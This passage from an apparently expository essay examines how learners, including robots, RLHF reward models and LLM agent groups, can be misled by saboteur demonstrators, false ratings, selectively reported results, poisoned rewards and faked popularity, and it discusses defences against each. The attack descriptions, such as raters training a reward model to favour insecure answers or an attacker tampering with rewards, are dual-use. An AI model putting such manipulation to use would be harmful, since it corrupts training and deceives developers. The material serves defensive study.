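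In this experiment, 97% of participants showed a conformist bias, which the researchers measured by how sharply the chance of choosing a line rose with its popularity. People needed less agreement when there were more options. They had an even chance of choosing a line when 75% of the others had chosen it from two lines, 50% from four, or 35% from six.

Copying a line chosen by 35% of demonstrators is sensible if errors are random, since each of six lines would attract only about 17% of choices by chance. But saboteurs can agree to back the same wrong line, and a coordinated 35% might win as much trust as an honest 35%. Muthukrishna and colleagues did not test this, as they used no deception.

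Their second experiment came closer to testing unreliable information. The same people compared 30 pairs of lines, and a computer replaced up to 40% of the answers they saw with random ones. Participants knew the replacement rate but responded to it only slightly, changing about 16% of their decisions when all the answers were real and about 11% when 40% were random. Between 85% and 91% of participants still showed a conformist bias, depending on whether the analysis allowed for the replacements.

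People conformed least at the highest rate of random errors, where they followed the majority barely more than unbiased copiers would. Theory had predicted that they would conform more strongly as errors increased, because a large majority rarely arises by chance.

People can also learn whether majorities deserve their trust. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 participants, in which people adjusted how they learned from others according to the rewards they received. A false majority might therefore lose its followers over time, but only if they find out that it misled them.

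### How language models respond to majorities

In *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning*, Horibe, Abe and colleagues gave groups of AI agents a bandit task, which resembles choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs. The payoffs changed during the task, so a good choice could become a bad one. Some agents ran on GPT-5.2 and others on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

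The researchers fitted a learning model to the agents' choices. GPT-5.2 agents soon stopped exploring and conformed strongly, which locked the whole group into the same choice (collective lock-in). Claude agents continued to explore. In mixed groups, behaviour changed abruptly at a ratio of two GPT agents to three Claude agents. The GPT agents' strategies also shifted markedly with the make-up of the group, while the Claude agents' strategies stayed almost the same at that ratio. A developer therefore cannot predict how a mixed group will behave by testing each model alone.

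The contrast between these two models may not hold for their successors, but other models have shown similar lock-in. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents that saw others making good choices soon concentrated on the same options. Groups running on GPT-OSS tried far fewer options than agents working alone. Forcing these groups to explore independently raised the number they tried by about 1.3. Forced exploration improved the results of Qwen agents, but those that could see others' choices still did slightly worse than those that could not.

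Neither study included saboteurs. Lock-in would help one, though, because a group that has stopped exploring is unlikely to discover that its shared choice is bad. A saboteur might only need to influence the first few choices.

### Medians and discarded demonstrations

When behaviour is a quantity such as grip force, copying the median protects a learner much as copying the majority does, because a few extreme values cannot move the median as far as they can move the mean. Suppose five honest people hold a wine glass at 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3 newtons, and two saboteurs squeeze much harder. If the saboteurs use 12 newtons each, the mean rises to about 7.0, and if they use 60 newtons each, it rises to about 20.7, but the median is 5.1 in both cases.

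More saboteurs can shift the median, but as long as they are a minority, they cannot push it outside the range of honest answers. With four saboteurs, the median is 5.3 newtons, the firmest honest grip, but six can set it to any force they choose. A grip also has an angle and a height, though, and taking the median of each separately can produce a combination that nobody demonstrated.

Another approach is to discard demonstrations that do not fit the rest. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method of this kind. It gives each demonstration a weight between zero and one, and the weights add up to the number of demonstrations the developer is willing to trust. The method looks for the weights that leave the least randomness, or entropy, in the learned policy. The idea is that demonstrations of the same skill reinforce one another,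 while a contradictory one makes the policy less certain.

In a small grid world, the method gave two correct demonstrations equal weight and adversarial ones no weight. The resulting policy was 83% accurate, compared with 100% when all demonstrations were correct. In two standard control tasks, a car climbing a hill and a jointed pendulum swinging upwards, a few adversarial demonstrations worsened the performance of ordinary behaviour cloning but not of this method. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method that Hussein and colleagues tested performed about as badly as random actions.

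The method could recognise random demonstrations even when they outnumbered correct ones, because random actions add entropy wherever they occur. Saboteurs who all demonstrate the same wrong behaviour are as consistent as experts, so the method can detect them only when they are in the minority. Discarding outliers can also remove an honest person who knows something the others do not, and it fails if most demonstrators have different needs from the learner.

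### Making dishonest ratings unprofitable

People who rate a system's outputs may lie to get the system they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to combine ratings that removes this incentive. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by rating dishonestly.

An example adapted from their proofs shows how a rater can gain by lying. Two people rate a chatbot's answers, one caring only about brevity and the other only about detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. A method that maximises total satisfaction picks A, with a total of 1, over B, with 0.75. The first rater then pretends to dislike detail as much as he likes brevity. His apparent satisfaction with A falls to 0, so the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the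 method picks B. His real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that fully preventing such manipulation limits how well a method can satisfy the raters. A theorem from voting theory implies that a strategyproof method, in which no rater can gain by misreporting preferences, must either always obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options, whatever the others want. In the worst case, any strategyproof method with n raters achieves no more than 1/n of the best possible average satisfaction.

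Their own method avoids this limit by making extra assumptions and allowing a small incentive to lie. It first estimates how much each rater values each feature of the output, with a margin of error. For every combination of values within those margins, it takes each feature's median across raters. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these sets of medians. Exaggerating a preference gains a rater little because one extreme value hardly moves a median.

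If the outputs have d features and each rater makes m comparisons, the most that a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/m). Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit, provided that they cover the possible policies equally well. The loss compared with the best policy has an upper bound that grows roughly as

√(d/n) + n√(d/m)

The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average, and it shrinks as more raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating what each rater wants, and taking the median multiplies it by n, the number of raters. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons, which raises the total eightfold. The factor of n remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

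These guarantees also require each rater's satisfaction to be a weighted sum of known features, and the system must be able to vary each feature independently. A chatbot cannot always do that, since a very short answer has little room for detail. They cover only one dishonest rater at a time, with everyone else's ratings held fixed. Several raters who lie together, or one person with several accounts, could still benefit from lying.

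## When does copying the most successful behaviour protect a learner?

Following the majority fails when only a few people have found the best way to do something. Suppose the kitchen buys a new kind of thin glass, and only two people in ten have worked out how to hold it. A robot that watches five random people and follows the majority will learn the right grip about 6% of the time. If the robot could see how many glasses each person broke, it could copy whoever broke the fewest and learn the right grip whenever at least one of the five used it, which is 67% of the time. This is payoff-biased copying, and how well it protects the robot depends on how the robot finds out about payoffs.

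### True payoffs and claimed payoffs

In the standard model of payoff bias, the learner adopts the correct behaviour if any of the n demonstrators it samples shows it. If a share p of all demonstrators behave correctly, the chance of success is

P(adopt the correct behaviour) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n demonstrators are wrong. The rule tolerates a very large share of bad demonstrators. Even if nine in ten are wrong, a learner that samples 25 people succeeds 93% of the time. It makes no difference whether the other people are clumsy or hostile, because their broken glasses give them away.

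The model assumes that the learner sees payoffs truly. Suppose instead that the robot relies on what people report, and that saboteurs always claim the best result. The robot now copies a saboteur whenever its sample contains one:

P(copy a saboteur) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

If 10% of demonstrators are misleading (ε = 0.1), the probability of sampling at least one of them is 0.41 with five demonstrators and 0.93 with 25. Sampling more demonstrators therefore makes copying the highest claimed payoff more dangerous, whereas it would make copying the majority safer.

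Limiting what people can claim helps only a little. If the best possible report is "no glasses broken" and every honest person can truthfully say so, the robot has to choose at random among tied reports. It then copies a saboteur 10% of the time, as often as if it had ignored payoffs.

The robot could also copy a behaviour only if several people report success with it. With 25 demonstrators and ε = 0.1, it would have to require reports from at least five people to reduce the chance that saboteurs meet the threshold to 10%. But if one honest person in ten had discovered a better grip, the same threshold would make the robot ignore the discovery 90% of the time.

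Another possible defence is to distrust results that look too good. Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, modelled an employer who decides whether to keep a worker after seeing a noisy signal of the worker's quality. The worker can alter the amount of noise. In equilibrium, the employer keeps the worker only if the signal is neither too bad nor too good. These workers can make their results more or less variable but cannot invent them, whereas a saboteur who can invent a result and knows the accepted range will claim one inside it.

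### Honest luck and proportional imitation

Copying the best result can also mislead when everyone is honest, because some good results are due to luck. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), the economist Karl Schlag worked out how to allow for this. In his model, each member of a population repeatedly chooses an action with an uncertain payoff. After each round, each member sees the action and latest payoff of one other member, then decides whether to switch. Members remember nothing from earlier rounds.

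The obvious rule in this situation is "imitate if better", which means switching whenever the other person did better. Schlag proposed a more cautious rule, proportional imitation. If the learner received x and the other person received a higher payoff y, the learner switches with probability

P(switch) = (y − x) / (H − L)

where H and L are the highest and lowest payoffs possible. The learner never copies someone who did worse and never tries an action that it has not observed.

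Suppose polishing glasses by hand always earns 2 points. A polishing machine earns 10 points when it works, which is 40% of the time, and nothing when it jams, so it earns more on average (4 points). Under "imitate if better", a hand polisher who observes a machine user switches 40% of the time, and a machine user who observes a hand polisher switches 60% of the time. If half the population uses each method, the machine's share falls from 50% to 45% after one round, and in a very large population it eventually disappears.

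Under proportional imitation, the chance of switching depends on how much better the other person did. A hand polisher who sees the machine work switches with probability 8/10, so the overall chance of switching to the machine is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. A machine user whose machine jammed switches with probability only 2/10, so the chance of switching back is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. The machine's share now rises from 50% to 55%.

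Schlag proved that this works for every set of payoff distributions within the known range. He called a rule improving if it never lowers the expected payoff, whatever the actions are worth and however many people use each one. A rule is improving only if it relies on imitation and the net tendency to switch between two actions is proportional to the difference between the payoffs observed. Proportionality matters because the average of a proportional response equals the response to the average difference. "Imitate if better" depends on how often one action pays more than another, not on how much more, so it is reliable only in special cases, such as when luck affects every action equally. Among all improving rules, proportional imitation with the formula above gives the largest expected gain. Other rules match that gain, but this one involves the least switching.

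A learner that can observe two other people faces a similar choice. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, found that the best rules sometimes copy the second most successful person, although they copy the most successful one more often. A robot that always copies the top scorer therefore gives high scores too much weight, even when nobody is lying.

Schlag's models contain no liars. If some are added, proportional imitation can protect learners better or worse than "imitate if better", depending on how much the correct behaviour earns. Suppose a tenth of a large population are saboteurs who always show a false behaviour and claim it earns 10 points. It actually earns nothing, and the correct behaviour earns v points. The rest are honest learners who each observe one random person per round and measure their own payoffs accurately. Under "imitate if better", about 11% of the honest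 learners are using the false behaviour at any time once the population settles. Under proportional imitation, the share is (10 − v)/(9v), which is about 1% if the correct behaviour earns 9 points, 11% if it earns 5, and 44% if it earns 2.

Proportional imitation makes learners who are already doing well slow to follow a liar. It also makes misled learners slow to return to the correct behaviour when even that behaviour earns little. They recover only because they can measure their own payoffs, so a robot that copies once and never checks the result cannot recover this way.

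The rule also depends on knowing the range of possible payoffs in advance. If a robot uses the highest reported payoff as its upper limit, a saboteur can almost stop it from learning from honest people with a single false claim of 1,000 points. The chance that a hand polisher switches after seeing the machine work then falls from 80% to less than 1%.

### Why the top performer may not be the most able

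Proportional imitation compares actions, but developers often want to find the most able people and train a system on whatever they do. The highest score can be a poor guide to ability when luck affects some people's results more than others'. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed this in a 2012 model, which *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains. In the model, performance depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to later success. Ability varies less between people than this reinforcement does. An extreme result therefore suggests strong reinforcement, which can turn a little early luck into a very high score.

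A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose people's ability varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's score is ability plus luck. Half of them work in quiet kitchens, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half in chaotic ones, where it has a standard deviation of 3. Both ability and luck follow the normal bell curve. If the robot sees only the scores, it should expect these abilities:

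| Score | Expected ability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 |

A score of 4 almost certainly comes from a chaotic kitchen, where scores mostly reflect luck, while a score of 2 could easily come from a quiet one, where they mostly reflect ability. So the robot would do better to copy someone who scored 2, unless it can find out which kitchen each person works in.

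Liu and Tsay give a real example from the American music charts, using data on 8,297 acts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 did much worse with their next single, which peaked on average between 40th and 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. A record label that wanted lasting talent would have done better to sign these acts than the ones with the biggest hits.

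Denrell and Liu point out in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, that the earlier argument requires uncertainty about how strong reinforcement is. It therefore does not follow that a learner should always copy the runner-up. If everyone knows that reinforcement is strong, products with a medium market share can be worse on average than some products with a smaller share. A product that took off early but achieved only moderate sales probably had little else in its favour. Among action and adventure films, average audience ratings rose with sales, then fell, then rose again among the biggest sellers. Denrell and Liu found no such dip among dramas, which open in far fewer cinemas, so early success has less chance to lead to further success.

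Stricter selection may not solve the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of those who survive selection can first rise and then fall. A developer who keeps only the top 1% of demonstrations by score may therefore get less able demonstrators than one who keeps the top 20%.

A demonstrator who really is the best may still give no better advice than others. *Tips From the Top* reports studies, with 8,693 participants in total, in which people played a game after receiving advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from others, but people who received it believed it had helped more. The best players had simply given more advice. This is a reason to doubt that text written by successful people is especially useful for training a language model.

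### True results chosen to mislead

When results vary widely by chance, a demonstrator can mislead a learner by showing only selected results, without inventing any. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled a strategy that the American tobacco industry adopted in the 1950s. The industry publicised independent studies that happened to favour it, and funded its own research but published only the favourable results. In 1954 its research committee sent a pamphlet promoting favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

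In the model, scientists compare two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, 55% of the time in a typical run, but at first nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and share their results with some or all of their colleagues. Everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Policy makers start out sceptical of B, run no tests, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends every policy maker only those that favour A.

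Under many conditions, the scientists became more than 99% sure that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Every result the policy makers received was genuine, and they drew the correct inference from each. They went wrong because the results they saw were not a fair sample.

A few selected results can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose 20 scientists each try B ten times in a round. About 26% of these studies will have more failures than successes, so the propagandist has about five results to pass on. An average study has one more success than failure, but an average result from the propagandist has about three more failures than successes. The five selected results therefore cancel out about 16 ordinary studies, so a policy maker has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists before the evidence favours B on average.

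This calculation, like the model, lets policy makers count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. If they recognised the duplicates, they would need to hear from only nine scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also found that removing double counting reduced the propagandist's influence, especially over policy makers who listened to many scientists. Developers who train a system on web text have the same reason to remove repeated reports of a single result.

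Larger studies also help, because their results are misleading less often. When B succeeds 55% of the time, about 13% of studies with 100 trials have more failures than successes, compared with fewer than 0.1% of studies with 1,000 trials. A larger difference between the actions also helps. If B succeeded 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-trial studies would be useful to the propagandist.

Adding scientists often does not help. If policy makers still listen to the same number of scientists, the extra ones mainly produce more misleading results for the propagandist to pick from. A long scientific debate can be harmful for the same reason.

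The propagandist can also run experiments and hide the unfavourable ones. Weatherall and colleagues found that this works best when each study is as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials of B, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-trial studies and publish only the 450 or so failures. A single study with all 1,000 trials would almost certainly show that B was better, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish.

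In the kitchen, a saboteur with access to everyone's recordings could send the robot only real recordings of a gentle grip letting a glass slip, so checking that each one is genuine would not help. The robot would need every recording, or a random sample it drew itself. Presenting both sides equally would not solve the problem either. In another version of the model, a journalist who did not intend to mislead reported one result for A and one for B in each round, which slowed the policy makers' acceptance of B. Similarly, a developer who balances a dataset so that each technique has the same number of successes would hide which technique succeeds more often.

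### Whose payoff is it?

Even a complete and truthful record of payoffs can mislead a learner if the demonstrator succeeds at other people's expense. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied copying in such a situation in *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*. Participants played an online game in groups of four for six rounds. In each round, each player could put up to 10 units into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the group.

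Suppose three players each contribute 10 units and the fourth contributes nothing. The pot of 30 becomes 60, and each player receives 15. The contributors gain 5 units each and the free rider gains 15. A learner who compares payoffs will copy the free rider, but if all four players contribute nothing, nobody gains. If all four had contributed 10, each would have gained 10. Theory therefore predicts that payoff-biased copying will spread selfish behaviour.

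The researchers gave some participants the information needed to use any of three strategies: copying the highest earner (payoff bias), following the group's average contribution (conformity), or copying the person with the best score in a quiz before the game, which served as a measure of prestige. They compared eight statistical models with different combinations of these strategies and weighted each by how well it was likely to predict new data. The two best models included payoff bias and had a combined weight of 0.61. The four models that included conformity had a combined weight of only 0.10. Adding prestige to payoff bias improved predictions slightly.

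The evidence for payoff bias was inconclusive, and its effect was small. Average contributions began at about 6 units and changed little from round to round. In simulations, people's general willingness to cooperate explained the contributions better than copying did. The experiment therefore suggests which information people prefer to copy but does not show that payoff bias destroys cooperation within a few rounds.

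A machine may not have this willingness to cooperate unless its developers build it in. An AI sales assistant trained to copy the staff who earn the most commission could learn to mislead customers, even if nobody meant to mislead the assistant. Its developers would also need to measure what customers gained.

### Weighting demonstrations by quality

Engineers have built machine versions of payoff-biased copying that give more influence to better demonstrations. *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) describes several early ones. Two methods from 2019, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, require confidence scores for some of the demonstrations, indicating how likely each is to be good. T-REX, from the same year, requires someone to rank the demonstrations. It learns a reward that fits the ranking, then trains a policy to maximise that reward.

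These methods rely on whoever supplies the scores to report payoffs truthfully. A saboteur who can score or rank his own demonstrations can put them at the top. The danger is greater with T-REX, because a policy that maximises a false reward may go further in the wrong direction than any demonstrator did. If the robot learns from a ranking that firmer is better, it could squeeze harder than the saboteur did.

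Reliable scores are expensive, so Wang and colleagues wanted to do without them. Their method, SAIL, builds on the type of algorithm that Koev tested, in which a network learns to tell demonstrations from the learner's own attempts. SAIL treats that network's output as a reward and uses it to weight the demonstrations:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(K − r))

Here r is the learned reward for an action in a given situation, and K is a threshold. An action whose reward is 2 above K gets a weight of 0.88, while one whose reward is 2 below K gets 0.12. K starts near the median reward and falls during training, so the method gradually admits all but a few outliers.

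Wang and colleagues tested SAIL on simulated robots, using demonstrations from six saved versions of a policy with different skill levels. In one running task with poor demonstrations, SAIL scored 4,035, compared with 462 for the same method without weights and 870 for 2IWIL. In a swimming task, the weights made almost no difference, with scores of 54 and 52. *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, also from 2021, introduced a related method that calculates the weights from the network and the learner's current policy, again without anyone scoring the demonstrations.

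Neither method was designed to resist saboteurs. The bad demonstrators in Wang and colleagues' experiments were less skilled at the same task, and nothing coordinated their mistakes. The learned reward comes from the demonstrations, so a consistent group of false ones could raise the reward for the behaviour they show. Those demonstrations would then get more weight and influence the reward further. SAIL's falling threshold adds to the risk, because a false demonstration only has to avoid being among the few worst.

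The same loop can arise when developers use a learned reward model to choose a language model's training answers. If malicious raters have trained the reward model to give high scores to answers with a certain security flaw, it will select those answers. To break the loop, the developers need some judgements that the suspected raters could not influence.

### When rewards can be poisoned cheaply

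In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also corrupt payoffs directly by changing the reward a learner receives after it acts. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether an attacker can succeed by changing rewards by only a small total amount depends partly on the task. The paper assumes an attacker who watches the learner, can alter each reward, and wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy.

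Such an attack can require little interference, because the attacker may only need to act when the learner departs from the target policy. The interference makes each departure look unrewarding, so the learner departs less and less often. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable if the average interference per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The attack must also work on any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero with experience.

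Their main theorem gives an exact test for tasks in which rewards, and the chances of moving from one situation to another, are weighted sums of known features. The test looks for a set of false rewards that meets three conditions:

- In every situation that the target policy reaches, the target action looks better than every alternative by at least some margin.
- The rewards for the target actions stay the same.
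- The weights that produce the false rewards stay within a fixed limit.

If the largest possible margin is above zero, the task is attackable. Otherwise it is intrinsically robust against that target, and any successful attack requires an amount of manipulation that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This holds even if the learner uses a standard algorithm with no special defence.

A simplified version of the kitchen task shows where the robustness comes from. Suppose the robot can grip a glass at 5, 15 or 25 newtons and assumes that the reward changes linearly with force. The true rewards are 9, 5 and 1. A saboteur who wants the robot to use 25 newtons leaves that reward at 1 and changes the rewards for 5 and 15 newtons to 0 and 0.5. The three rewards still lie on a straight line but now rise with force, so the attack takes little tampering.

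If the saboteur wants the robot to use 15 newtons, that grip has to look better than both of the others. A straight line cannot be highest in the middle, so the saboteur has no easy way to do this. For the same reason, the robot could not learn that 15 newtons was best even if that were true. The protection also covers only that target, so the robot is still vulnerable to a push towards 25 newtons, a force that breaks the glass.

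For more realistic tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first trained a model to approximate the environment with suitable features, then applied their test to the approximation. Tasks classed as robust were much harder to poison than those classed as attackable. However, the theorem does not guarantee robustness in the original environment, and its proof covers an attacker who knows the task completely. The evidence on attackers who have to estimate the task comes from these experiments.

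## Is prestige a safe guide to whom to copy?

A learner that cannot measure success can decide whom to copy by seeing whom other people watch and copy. Suppose the robot starts work in a kitchen where nobody records breakages, but the staff gather to watch one colleague handle the best glasses. Copying that colleague makes sense if the staff can recognise good work, but it is dangerous if they are the colleague's accomplices, or if each of them is watching only because the others are.

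### Why attention can reveal skill

In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argued that natural selection favoured people who could identify and copy the most successful members of their group. Copying a skill well requires spending time close to someone who has it, so learners began to offer respect and favours in exchange for access. The most skilled people therefore attracted the most followers, and a newcomer who could not judge skill could use the number of followers as a guide instead.

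Copying prestigious people is most useful when skill is hard to see. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of hunting large, scattered animals, where the size of the catch depends heavily on luck. A newcomer learns little about a hunter's skill from watching one hunt, but the neighbours have watched many. Following the hunter with the most followers therefore lets the newcomer benefit from many people's observations, as copying a majority of independent judges would, unless most of the followers are only following one another.

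Field studies give mixed evidence on how well prestige tracks skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation for hunting did better on tests of archery, strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not on tests of eyesight. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, a study found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that this study asked people to name important men, which mixes prestige with power. Men in formal positions received 72% of the nominations.

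Researchers divide the signs of prestige into two types. First-order cues are features of the demonstrator, such as a title, a chef's jacket or a confident manner. Second-order cues come from how other people treat the demonstrator, such as how many watch, defer to or copy that person.

### How each type of cue spreads behaviour

Nakata and colleagues modelled the two types separately, using one formula for both:

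P(copy demonstrator k) = v_k^ξ / Σ_j v_j^ξ

Here v_k is the prestige of demonstrator k, and the exponent ξ sets how much prestige matters. When ξ = 0, the learner picks a demonstrator at random. In the first-order version, prestige is fixed at 10 for ten individuals in a population of 100 and at 1 for the other 90. In the second-order version, everyone starts with a prestige of 1, and each individual's prestige is then the number of times others have chosen them.

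If a borrowed jacket gives a saboteur a prestige of 10 while his nine colleagues each have a prestige of 1, the formula implies that a learner with ξ = 1 copies him 53% of the time, compared with 10% without the jacket. A learner with ξ = 0.4 copies him 22% of the time.

In the simulations, each individual held one of two traits, copied a demonstrator's trait in each of 1,000 rounds, and sometimes switched at random. When random switches were rare, one trait soon took over in both versions, and the other occasionally replaced it. When switches were twenty times as common, neither trait took over for long in the first-order version. In the second-order version, one trait still dominated at any given time, but which one changed often and abruptly. With ξ = 1, more than 80% of the population could change trait in a single round.

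Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to inequality in prestige. Ten equally prestigious individuals rarely all switch traits at once, but copying can concentrate prestige on very few people, and then most of the population follows when one of them switches. The traits in this model have no payoffs, so a trait's popularity is not evidence that it is good, and nobody in the model deceives anyone. But the argument extends easily to deceit, because a saboteur who became the most-copied person could change almost everyone's behaviour at once.

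### When copying crowds out judgement

Real learners usually have some idea of how well a demonstrator is doing. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, combined this with prestige. In their model, learners choose demonstrators one after another, and the chance of choosing demonstrator j is proportional to

α × S_j + (1 − α) × K_j

where S_j is the demonstrator's apparent success, K_j is the number of learners who have already chosen that demonstrator, and α is the weight on success.

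The first learner can choose only by success, but the counts of earlier choices soon matter more. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrators, each with a success close to 1, and α = 0.1. The success terms add up to about 100, and every choice adds 0.9 to the prestige terms. The two totals are equal after about 111 choices, and from then on most learners follow earlier ones. With α = 0.01, this happens after about ten choices.

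Egozi and Ram proved that if all learners use the same α, prestige does not change how many followers a demonstrator can expect on average. It makes the actual number depend more on chance. They compare success to natural selection and prestige to genetic drift, the random change that is strongest in small populations. A population of N individuals behaves roughly like one of this size in which everyone judges by success alone:

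N_e = αN + (1 − α)

With N = 1,000 and α = 0.01, N_e is only 11. Suppose a tenth of the population starts with a behaviour that is 5% less successful than the alternative. According to the formula that Egozi and Ram adapted from population genetics, the worse behaviour practically never takes over when α = 1. It takes over less than 0.01% of the time when α = 0.1, and about 6% of the time when α = 0.01.

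That calculation includes no liars, but the model can show what fake followers would do. Nine of the ten people in the kitchen have a success of 1, while the saboteur breaks every glass and has a success of 0, so no learner would copy him. But if α is 0.5 and he arranges for ten fake followers before the first real learner arrives, that learner copies him with probability 10/19, or 53%. The probability stays at 53% on average however many honest learners arrive, because each adds to the counts in the same proportions.

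Egozi and Ram also let each learner choose the value of α that minimised its own error. Later learners then relied more on prestige, and their average error fell to 0.046, from more than 0.74 when everyone used the same fixed α. The early learners in these simulations were genuine and judged success almost perfectly. Fake followers would do the most damage to late learners who had good reason to trust follower counts.

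### Do people notice when prestige is worthless?

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports a quiz experiment in which prestige arose from participants' own choices. The experiment began with 269 people in 30 groups of up to ten, and 225 finished. They answered 100 two-choice questions on subjects such as geography and art history. On any question, they could copy a group member instead of answering themselves.

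In the first 40 questions, people in two of the three conditions could see one another's scores before choosing whom to copy, and they copied the top scorer about 94% of the time. People in the control condition saw only random ID numbers. For the remaining 60 questions, anyone who wanted to copy had to choose between seeing how often each person had been copied earlier and seeing other information that depended on the condition. The table gives the researchers' estimates, converted from log-odds to percentages, of how often people chose to see the copying counts.

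| What the copying counts were based on | Alternative on offer | Chose the counts | 89% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Random ID numbers | 96% | 79% to 99% |
| Scores | Scores | 3% | 0.4% to 14% |
| Random ID numbers | Random ID numbers | 83% | 45% to 97% |

The first two rows fit the theory well. People used prestige when it reflected success and ignored it when they could see success directly. Brand and colleagues conclude from the third row that there is no strong evidence that people prefer uninformative prestige. This is correct because the interval includes 50%, but the best estimate is still a strong preference. The experiment therefore does not establish that people can tell informative prestige from uninformative prestige.

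The copying counts did not clearly improve results either. Average scores were 69.7% where people could use informative prestige, 69.5% where they could also see scores, and 66.9% in the control condition, but the differences were too uncertain to be reliable. Most participants hardly copied at all, which left little room for a benefit. The three best players happened to be in the control condition, where nobody could see how good they were, so others copied them only two, three and five times.

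Nobody faked anything in this experiment, but an earlier one by Atkisson and colleagues (2012) used a fictional sign of prestige. Participants designed virtual arrowheads and saw made-up figures for how long other players had looked at each design. Even when real scores became available in the last part of the experiment, participants relied on the viewing times about as much as on the scores. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that participants may have got used to the viewing times, which had been their only guide until then.

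### Famous for something else

Prestige earned in one field can carry over to another. Henrich and Gil-White expected this because a learner often cannot tell which of a successful hunter's habits lead to success, and so does best to copy them all. As a result, the learner sometimes copies useless habits, such as carrying a lucky charm, along with useful ones, such as the hunter's way of aiming.

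Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this in a second quiz, which 397 people started. When participants could choose between seeing who had been copied on the current topic and who had been copied on a different one, they chose the current topic about 95% of the time. But when the only alternative was a random ID number, they chose prestige from a different topic about 89% of the time. This was reasonable, because people who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on the others. Participants copied on only 7% of questions in this condition, compared with 14% to 20% in the others, which suggests they knew the information was weak.

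The quiz topics were clearly labelled, and everyone had tried all of them. Prestige outside a quiz is seldom labelled so clearly. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, studied 150 people in 30 existing groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs. Members' prestige was unrelated to their scores in a general-knowledge quiz, but the groups still tended to choose their best scorer rather than their most prestigious member to answer the bonus questions.

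An admired pastry chef who handles wine glasses badly is an unrepresentative demonstrator. A robot that knows only that people admire the chef will copy the grip, but a robot that also knows what they admire the chef for can copy someone else's. A saboteur could exploit a robot that doesn't know the reason for the admiration by becoming genuinely popular for something easy and then demonstrating something else.

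### Turning a popularity chart upside down

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested the effects of false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They set up a website where 12,207 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Once real counts had built up, the researchers inverted them, giving the most popular song the count of the least popular, the second most popular the count of the second least popular, and so on. Later visitors saw the false ranking, and the site added their real downloads to the false counts.

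For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. The inversion also left popularity a poorer guide to how much people liked a song when they judged it alone, and it reduced the number of songs visitors downloaded overall.

This recovery did not happen in the kitchen calculation, where fake followers kept their influence permanently. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover when only a small minority choose it. If enough people resist the popular choice and pick what is best, their choices give others a reason to do the same. In the kitchen, the influence of the counts grew with every choice until hardly anyone judged for themselves, whereas visitors to the music site could always listen before they downloaded.

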